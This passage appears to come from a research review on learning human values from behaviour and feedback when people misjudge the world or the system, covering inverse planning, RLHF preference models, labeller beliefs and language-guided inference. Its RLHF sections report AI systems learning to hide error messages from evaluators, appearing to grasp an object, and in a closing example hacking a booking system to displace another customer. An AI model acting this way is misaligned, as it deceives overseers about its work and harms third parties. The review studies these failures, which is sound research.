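- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and the learner then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

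The policies came from simulated people on 14-by-14 maps with a reward or penalty on seven squares. One type planned optimally, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident that their moves would succeed, or underconfident about it. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for 12 in all. The score is the true reward that a machine would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

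| How the learner models the person | Five biases without noise | Five biases with noise | All 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.4% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 74.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 86.5% | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts out optimal, then adjusts | 86.6% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
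| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 95.3% | 56.0% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either standard assumption. It beat assuming Boltzmann noise by more for the types without noise, and almost all of its advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy types. For people with a consistent bias and no noise, assuming optimality worked just as well as learning the planner. The exact calculation did better than either, although it didn't account for the biases, because a neural network only approximates planning. Even with an optimal person, the learned planners scored 86.9% and 88.5%, compared with 98.1% for the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of flexibility, and they recommend an approach between assuming known biases and learning everything from data. But the exact calculation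 did very badly with several noisy types, so an exact method that assumes the wrong amount of noise isn't a safe alternative.

The learner improved most clearly for noisy people who struggled with temptation. When it was given the rewards in some tasks, it scored above 98% for both the naive and the sophisticated type, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption. For the other biases, the scoring may have hidden some errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even if she takes an odd route, and that a machine can then score well by going there and staying. Alice's unnoticed door would be a harder case, because she never reaches the place she would like best.

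In another version, the network learned the planner and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, and the score fell to 2.6%. Yet on new maps with the same rewards and different walls, this version predicted an optimal person's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A learner can therefore get better at predicting people's actions while learning almost nothing about what they want.

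*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids the approximate planner by training a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. It still needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, and it produces no separate estimate of the person's beliefs, which a machine would need in order to correct her mistake.

### What each method needs

| Method | What researchers supply | Data in the main tests | What becomes harder in larger tasks |
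|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | The reward and a list of attention biases | 125 trips on a grid, or 12 minutes of driving | The number of possible construals |
| Evans and colleagues | The possible beliefs and types of impatience, with a prior | One to three short walks | Planning for every combination of wants, beliefs and biases |
| Reddy and colleagues | Training tasks with known rewards, and a general form for the believed dynamics | 1,000 demonstrations per task in simulation, and 45 games per player | Choosing between many beliefs that fit |
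| Shah and colleagues | A similar way of planning across tasks, plus known rewards or near-optimal behaviour | 8,000 complete policies | The network's errors in planning |

A learner needs to observe less behaviour when researchers supply more assumptions about what could explain it. Evans and colleagues can learn something from one detour because they specify its possible explanations in advance. But the learner can infer the wrong values if the true explanation isn't among them. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that models impatience but not this kind of misjudgment might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It might even delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

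Tasks with known rewards offer some protection, because researchers can check whether the learner infers those rewards correctly before trusting it on other tasks. The check works only if people make the same mistakes in both sets of tasks. Someone who knows the shortcuts to the dentist may get lost on the other side of town, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Known rewards are also easiest to find in games and errands, where people's goals are clear.

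### Evidence from real people

Recent research with real people mostly infers one part of the problem at a time. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used records of where professional players aimed their serves. If the players were using the equilibrium strategies of game theory, every way of serving would give them the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction and found that most elite servers could significantly raise their chances by serving differently. The players have practised serving for most of their lives, which suggests that experience doesn't always remove mistakes that lower the chance of winning. Rawat and Rust cite this study as a case of inferring beliefs when the goal is known. Its approach can't help when the learner doesn't know what someone wants.

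In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both a reward and how far ahead people plan. Their method trains several policies on one shared reward, summed over a different number of steps for each policy, and then estimates which mixture of policies best fits people's actions in each situation. They applied it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

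On episodes not used in training, the action the method predicted as most likely matched the person's 64.7% of the time on the road crossing, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The method lets foresight vary within an episode, and a version that kept it fixed did worse, at 61.7% and 67.5%. Simple imitation, which infers no reward, predicted people best, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

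The better model of planning made less difference to the inferred values. The rewards it inferred correlated at about 0.75 with the standard method's on the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway, and repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely. Kim and colleagues didn't test which rewards were closer to what the participants wanted, so the better predictions don't show that the method inferred their values more accurately. On the highway, its estimates of how much each person's foresight changed near another car also agreed poorly across repeated training runs. Foresight is also only one part of understanding, since someone can plan many steps ahead with a false belief about where the first one leads.

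Human observers may use information that all these methods leave out. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people read 16 everyday stories about sharing food. In one study, 481 people judged how much a character wanted the food, and in another, 237 people judged both the desire and the physical effort. They inferred a stronger desire when someone went to more trouble to eat something, but their judgments also depended on how close the two characters were. A learner that watches a woman share a friend's lunch may need to know about the friendship as well as her appetite and her beliefs about the food.

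To test joint inference directly, researchers would need to study real people, give them a goal that is hidden from the learner, and deliberately create a misunderstanding. They could ask participants to reach a particular place, mislead some of them about which doors are open, and check whether the learner infers both the destination and the mistake. The test would also need a second-best destination, because the problem is hardest when behavior caused by a misunderstanding looks like a sensible choice.

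## Preference comparisons by people who misjudge what a system will do

The methods covered so far mostly learn from what people do, but many AI systems learn from people's judgments of what the system does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs, or two short clips of behaviour, and pick the one they prefer. A program fits a reward model to their choices, so that the preferred ones tend to get higher scores, and then trains the system to score well. Developers have used RLHF and its variants to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

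Fitting the reward model requires a human model. The standard one is the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(person prefers h to h′) = σ( total reward in h − total reward in h′ ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h and h′ are the two clips. If one clip contains 1 more unit of reward than the other, the person picks it 73% of the time.

Comparisons can show people outcomes they would never have reached themselves. If Alice never notices the bakery's door, her walks don't reveal how much she likes the bakery. But if she watches one clip of a robot arriving at the bakery and another of it arriving at the fast-food restaurant, her choice between them reveals which place she prefers. For this reason, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) suggest in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations.

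This advantage disappears if the clips stop too early. Suppose one clip ends with the robot in front of the building and the other ends as the robot sets off down the street. The robot hasn't reached any coffee in either, so the standard formula predicts that Alice will pick each clip half the time. But Alice thinks about what will happen next. She believes the building is locked, so she picks the street clip, and the learner infers that she likes robots to be in the street.

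### Three models of a choice between clips

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways in which a person might score a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T.

| Score | Formula | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Only what happens in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [ Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ) ] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | What happens in the clip, plus what she expects afterwards |

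The V in the last row is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and every step costs 1. Clip A costs 1 and ends at the left edge of the grid. Clip B costs 2 but brings the robot closer to the treasure. Partial return favours A, although most people would choose B. Someone might choose A if she wrongly believed that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A learner that uses cumulative advantage and assumes she knows the real grid will infer that she wants the robot to move left. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can attribute her choice to a high V at the left edge, without changing its estimate of r.

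Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must correctly rank the person's preferences between complete futures. Second, she must compare two clips by comparing the futures she imagines after them. One fixed policy and one fixed set of dynamics must generate these futures, and where a clip ends must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Some pair (r, V) then explains all her choices between clips, and in every pair that does, r ranks complete futures correctly, even if the dynamics she imagines are completely wrong.

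The proof relies on choices between all possible clips, because some comparisons reveal much more about rewards than others. If two clips end in the same state, V(s_T) cancels out and only the rewards in the clips affect the choice.

One test of the method used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid with 25 squares. One believed that the grid wrapped around, and therefore valued every corner. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the person's expectations about the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended on the same square.

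Whether a learner infers the right goals also depends on how people actually choose. The next table gives the results with unlimited data, assuming the learner knows the true dynamics where it needs them.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right | Can be wrong | Right |
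| Cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Right | Right | Right |
| Cumulative advantage, with wrong beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails in the third row, where a person judges each move by comparing it with the move she thinks best. Her false beliefs affect every judgment, and none of the three learners can remove their effect. Marklund and Van Roy have no data from real people, so we don't know which row describes real people best. People may also change their expectations as they watch. Someone who sees the robot bump into the left edge may realise that the grid doesn't wrap around, and a single fixed V can't represent that change.

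### Means treated as ends

RLHF commonly assumes partial return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this assumption can cause severe failures even when the person's expectations are correct. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes the means for the end will cook more vegetables.

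The main example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. At the terminal goal, it collects a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a system that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two states. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12 per step. A system that stays in the instrumental state averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

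The expected future reward V is very different from the reward r. If we set V to 0 in the common state, it is 16.8 in the instrumental state and 18.9 at the terminal goal. V is high in the instrumental state because the goal is only one step away. Suppose the learner infers a mixture of the two, (1 − β)r + βV, where β is the degree of confusion, not the rationality parameter from earlier sections. We can work out what a system trained on this mixture would do using the formulas in the paper's appendix.

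| Degree of confusion | Inferred average reward for moving on | Inferred average reward for staying in the instrumental state | True average reward of the policy that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The system switches from the best policy to the worst when the degree of confusion passes about 13%. If the goal is worth 1,000 and ε is 1/100, it switches at about 1%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

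They also prove that the standard method can produce the largest possible confusion. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and judge them by bootstrapped return. The reward in the starting state cancels out, so their choices depend only on V in the two states where the steps end. A learner that assumes partial return then infers that V is the reward. With ε at 1/15, the resulting system gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.08. With longer clips, the standard method infers a mixture of reward and value. Changing the formula alone wouldn't fix the single-step case, because those choices contain no separate information about r. The learner would also need to know what future the person imagined, or to see her compare other kinds of clips.

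Something similar has happened in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained with a learned reward function to play the game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. As in the three-state example, the agent can't return to the goal, because the game ends there, but it can stay in a promising place for any length of time.

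Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward model gives credit for each short success, the therapist may keep asking for short ones, since a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, and their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example.

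### What labellers think the system can do

What a person expects to happen after a clip also depends on how capable she thinks the system is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives very well and much worse if it drives badly. A labeller, who provides comparisons for training, may choose the cliff road because she overestimates how well the car drives.

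They model her choices with cumulative advantage, but replace the best possible policy with the policy she believes the system will follow. They then define the ideal belief as the one whose labels would lead to the best trained system, given a fixed set of comparisons. If her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by at most δ, the expected return of the trained system falls by at most

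δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore lead to a loss of up to 10. The theorem assumes that each clip shows a single step, that labels contain no random errors, and that the trained system satisfies every label. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief accurately predicts how well the trained system will do, which doesn't follow from the definition. An appendix gives a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the system visits the state where it occurs.

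Their own simulation shows that the two can differ. An agent that sometimes moved at random had to reach a goal on a 49-square grid without falling off a cliff. Simulated labellers assumed various rates of random movement. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Rate the labeller assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
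| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the true rate was 10%, labellers who assumed a perfect agent produced twice the return of those who knew the true rate. Assuming perfection did more harm with clumsier agents, which learned to walk too close to the cliff.

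Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's beliefs about a system affect their labels. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and a few more at random to equalise the groups.

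The videos seem to have changed both beliefs and preferences. People who saw the crashes wrote less favourably about the car's skills, according to ratings by the language model GPT-4, and they chose the safer clips more often than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash video might have made people more cautious about driving in general, although the question about skills was about this car. The study didn't train a car on the labels, so it doesn't show how much the difference would matter.

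Value learning can go wrong even when a labeller's belief about the system is accurate. Suppose a labeller likes to travel fast but chooses slow clips because she knows the car is clumsy. Her labels suit this car, but a standard reward model trained on them may learn to reward slow driving for its own sake. If a company uses the same reward model for a more capable car, that car will drive too slowly for her.

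### When the learner's model is wrong

The mismatch can also come from the learner. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that can't see the full state of the world. It estimates the hidden state from its observations, using a dynamics model learned from limited data. The people's labels follow the correct model, apart from random noise. The theorem therefore addresses the learner's misunderstanding and doesn't cover someone like Alice.

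They bound the error in the inferred reward by a sum of three terms:

- a statistical error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows
- an error from the learner's wrong estimates of the hidden state
- an error from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable.

More comparisons reduce only the first term of the bound. With the paper's choice of adjustment, the sum of the other two terms grows with the square root of the error in the hidden-state estimates when that error is small. To halve this sum, the learner must cut the error to about a quarter.

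The result holds only if old mistakes about the hidden state fade quickly as new observations arrive. It is also an upper bound, so the real error may be smaller. Still, it suggests that a developer with plenty of comparisons may gain more from improving the system's model of the world than from paying for more labels.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can also misjudge what has already happened. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as though the hand was holding the ball.

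In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees observations o and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that could have produced them. When she compares two clips, she prefers the one with the higher expected return under these beliefs. Standard RLHF doesn't model her beliefs, so it trains the system to do what looks best to her.

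In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 10, an openly reported failure −10, a hidden failure −12, and no attempt 0. An assistant that tries to install the software and reports its errors averages 0, while one that hides them averages −1. A hidden failure leaves an empty log. When the evaluator sees one, she assumes a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, so she values the log at −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (10 − 1.2)/2 = 4.4 on average, and training will favour it unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

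Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system makes the evaluator overestimate it more, so it appears to do better. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop her from underestimating it. For example, if she suspects that the assistant did nothing whenever its log is silent, it may learn to produce long logs she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

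A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for some of this, but may still be unable to infer her values, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose she sees the same success message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. The learner can then infer only their average value from her choices. If the average is 10, both cases may be worth 10, or success may be worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with hidden errors. A learner that settles on the second possibility will train the assistant to hide errors.

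In four simulated cases, a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices didn't determine her values in that case either. When her choices do determine them, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result is more encouraging than the earlier worst-case results for slightly wrong models of the dynamics.

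In reality, nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. If λ lists the features that are really present, ε lists the ones the evaluator thinks are present, and R gives the value she places on each, then

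true value = λ · R, and her feedback = ε · R

Suppose the features are "grasping the ball" and "near the ball". In a video shot from the front, the evaluator thinks both are present and gives a score of 10. In a video shot from the side, she sees that the hand is only near the ball and gives 0. The learner can infer that grasping is worth 10 and nearness is worth nothing. If the hand in the first video was actually only near the ball, that behaviour was worth 0, even though she gave it 10. With only the front view, the learner could infer only that the two features are worth 10 together. In general, Lang and Forré show that the learner can recover the true values if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations can be added and subtracted to produce every combination of features that actually occurs.

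The learner still has to know what she believed. Lang and Forré propose using a larger set of features that a linear formula can translate into hers, so that nobody has to write down her exact concepts. They suggest building this set from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Their paper is purely theoretical, so they don't test the proposal. A larger set may also require more varied feedback to determine the value of each feature.

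### Correcting beliefs or modelling them

When a short demonstration can correct a labeller's mistaken belief, correcting it is usually better than modelling it. The learner then doesn't have to guess what she believes, and any change in her choices shows how much the misunderstanding mattered. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them how the current version behaves. The demonstrations have to be representative, because a developer could use selective ones to hide failures and get more favourable labels. They also need updating as training changes what the system can do.

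Correcting people's expectations doesn't solve every problem in this section. In the three-state example, the person's expectations were already right, and the failure came from treating them as rewards. Developers can reduce that problem by showing clips that end in the same state, or clips long enough to include the outcome. An evaluator may also see everything and still not understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof she isn't competent to check. In such cases a learner may need to model her beliefs, but the evidence that this works comes from simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers knew.

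Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily collected judgments based on partial information with fewer, harder-to-collect judgments based on full information. The full-information judgments could also test a model of the evaluator's beliefs. If the model is right, it should predict how her choices change when she sees the hidden error messages.

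## Learning people's concepts from questions, features and language

Most of the methods so far infer a person's beliefs from her behaviour or rely on researchers to specify them. A machine can also ask the person to teach it a concept, answer a question or explain what she meant.

### When no known feature explains a correction

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward function has features for the arm's height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but none for distance from the laptop, so no weighting of its features explains the push well. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the robot to learn the missing feature.

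The robot first checks how well it can explain the push by applying the Boltzmann formula, estimating β along with the reward instead of fixing β in advance. If some combination of known features makes the push look sensible, the estimated β is high and the robot adjusts its weights as usual. If none does, β is low, and the robot treats this as a sign that a feature is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that ordinary uncertainty isn't enough because a learner that only compares its hypotheses with one another can't tell when all of them are wrong.

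The robot then asks for what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. The owner moves the arm to where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and draws it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't have to give any numerical ratings. The robot assumes only that the feature φ mostly decreases along the trace, so each pair of positions provides a comparison of which has the higher φ. It models these comparisons with the Boltzmann formula for two options, using φ in place of the reward.

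The average trace in the tests had 39 positions, which gives 741 comparisons. A neural network learns φ from these, and the robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero. Finally, the robot updates the weight using the original push, which its features can now account for.

When an expert taught a real robot arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network that learned everything from demonstrations. This held in three tasks and with every amount of data tried, although the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces. Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones, and rewards built on them still beat the network trained on expert demonstrations. But all the novices had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them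 which feature to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) later extended the method to teaching every feature from scratch. The extended method usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

The method depends on the robot detecting that it can't explain something. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, warn that a missing feature is hard to distinguish from a clumsy push, and that a flexible representation may explain a person's input without containing the concept she had in mind. Alice is an extreme case because a preference for fast food explains all her walks, so β would be high and the robot would never ask.

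### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for a different warning sign. Suppose a woman guides the arm across the table several times. She always keeps the cup upright, but passes the laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

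P(path) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path) )

Here θᵢ is how much she cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Only their product affects the path, so her demonstrations look the same whether she doesn't care about the feature or isn't paying attention to it.

The robot measures how much each feature varied between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in demonstrations from simulated people who did or didn't attend to that feature. It flags the features that varied a lot, says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the flagged features and on the old ones for the rest. In simulation, this worked better than asking about randomly chosen features.

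Twelve people then guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot named the feature it was unsure about, showed them the path it would take, or asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where 1 covers the full range of rewards, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They worsened it by 0.016 when the robot showed its path and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

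However, most of this advantage seems to have come from the weighting. When the robot weighted the new demonstrations the same way in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. The question helped largely because the robot could use it to identify what the person was attending to. A learner that asks such a question has less need to infer the person's construal, because the question has just influenced that construal.

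The study didn't test whether the robot could find the right feature, because the researchers made sure it always named the correct one. The diagnosis would also miss a consistent misunderstanding. For example, Alice takes the street every morning, and a learner that looks for variation would treat her consistency as a sign that she had paid attention.

Repeating a demonstration is hard for someone who struggled with it the first time, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot shows her two paths and asks which she prefers. The learner keeps what it inferred about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. As a result, the question it selects as most informative tends to compare two paths that differ on a neglected feature. A standard learner would keep everything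 it inferred from the demonstrations, including the false inference that she doesn't care about the laptop, and would use its first questions to correct this. The robot can also tell her which feature to focus on when she compares the paths.

In simulation, the better starting point improved the learned reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, with the largest gain, 30.8%, after four. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, the starting point and the explanation each improved the result significantly, and they helped more together. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 31.7 for the earlier group, who had guided the arm by hand. The researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

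Telling people to focus on one feature has a drawback, because they stop weighing it against the others. When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, explanations improved results for the first few questions, but results then got worse. One participant reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

Like the questions about expectations in reward design, these questions can also correct a person's beliefs.

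### Repairing a request in conversation

People give AI systems most of their instructions in words, which leave a lot out. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks for a poster to be made "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She has in mind bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable readings of the request. If she replies "make it less childish", the system may remove the colours she liked and keep all the text.

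Subramonyam and colleagues describe each reading as a frame. A frame lists the attributes that matter, such as colour and amount of text, along with the preferred value of each, which ones matter most, and how they depend on one another. It also includes what is allowed, what to optimise, and the broader idea behind the design, such as a birthday invitation or a children's museum. They call a difference between two frames conceptual misalignment if it matters for the task. Two people with quite different ideas of childhood can therefore still be aligned about a poster if those differences don't matter for its design.

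An alignment game is a conversation in which the two sides find such a difference and repair it. The framework lists 34 kinds of move. Some change the information available, as when the client says that children will see the poster from across a hallway. Others change how the system reasons, such as asking it to think of a museum instead of a birthday party. The rest edit the frame directly, such as putting readability ahead of novelty. When the client knows only that something feels wrong, a sensible first move is to locate the difference, perhaps by comparing two versions.

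One of their illustrations starts from an existing program that writes quiz questions from a textbook but sometimes had trouble identifying what to focus on. In the proposed game, the program shows the teacher the attributes it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher deletes that attribute and asks what a student would need to know to apply the idea to a new problem. The program then proposes attributes such as cause and effect, and the teacher gives them more weight.

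This is a design proposal rather than an experiment. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it over more than 200 hours of discussion, and they describe their examples as reinterpretations of other people's systems. They also say the frame on the screen needn't match what happens inside the model. The teacher could therefore correct the frame without fixing whatever produced the bad question, so she still has to check the next one.

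### What words add to actions

Words can also help a learner that is watching someone act. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who walks through a maze of locked doors to reach one of four gems. On the way, she says "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys, so the assistant has to work out which one she means.

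Their method assumes that she has a plan for both herself and the assistant, and that her actions and words both come from it:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The middle factor is the Boltzmann formula. For the last factor, the method assumes that she picks a few important steps from her plan and puts them into a sentence, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to phrase them that way. The assistant can then rule out the red keys that wouldn't help her get where she seems to be going. If she asks for one key but needs two, it can fetch both.

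Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on 30 maze problems and 25 household tasks, such as setting a table. The results table shows the average probability the method assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Maze | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In the maze, 100 human judges averaged 0.67. Nobody could have scored 1, because some problems fitted more than one goal. The language models in this experiment are very old, but the benefit of combining two sources of evidence doesn't depend on those models.

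The model has no variable for false beliefs. It assumes that the person plans with the real doors and keys, so it would misread Alice. But it would be easy to add a variable for her construal alongside those for the goal and the plan, and her words would then be especially useful. In the earlier example with β at 5, a learner that allowed an even chance that Alice had missed the door was stuck at a 33% probability that she preferred fast food, however many times it watched her walk down the street. Now suppose she says, as she sets off, "It's a pity I can't get to the bakery." To use invented numbers, she has a 20% chance of saying this if she prefers the bakery and hasn't noticed the door, and a 1% chance otherwise. The probability that she prefers fast food then falls from 33% to about 2%.

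### Letting a language model build the human model

Someone still has to decide that the model should include a belief about the door. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this decision. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions.

Given a story and a question, AutoToM proposes which mental variables matter, such as a character's goal, what she saw and what she believes. The language model suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, for example how likely someone with this goal and this belief would be to take this action. AutoToM then combines these by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or looks further back in the story. It compares models with the score

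U = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

where α is the cost of each extra variable. This removes much of the work of listing possible construals by hand, which was a serious limitation of the joint learner.

But the score is higher when a model is more confident, and concept misalignment makes a learner confident for bad reasons. After one walk, a model containing only Alice's goal is 96% sure that she prefers fast food, an uncertainty of about 0.25 bits. Adding her belief about the door lowers this probability to 33% and raises the uncertainty to about 0.91 bits. The better model therefore scores worse, even before the penalty for its extra variable. AutoToM would avoid the mistake if the language model included her belief in its first proposal, but adding the belief later would lower the score.

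Zhang and colleagues report the best results at the time on several theory-of-mind tests, and they say that language models working alone made systematic errors in complex scenarios. The studies they cite for those errors date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so we can't infer from them how often a current model would misread Alice. High scores on the usual tests wouldn't show this either. In a classic false-belief test, the model is told what a character saw and has to predict where she will look for something. A value learner often has to reason in the other direction, from where she went to what she wanted, without being told that she missed something.

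### Do capable models already know what people mean?

This work may soon be unnecessary. The objection is that a system clever enough to cause serious harm is also clever enough to understand what people want. Anca Dragan, a co-author of several of the papers discussed so far, recalls worrying around 2015 about a robot that enters a room to clean it and finds a beautiful house of cards. The robot could not have inferred that anyone would want to keep it. Today's language models can infer this without being trained for that case.

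In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan agrees that capable models will probably know what people want, but she worries that this is "not the optimization target we give" them. Developers fit a reward to people's flawed feedback instead of extracting the model's knowledge of human values and training it to act on that. For example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The assistant may know that she would object to the hack, but training has rewarded it for doing it.

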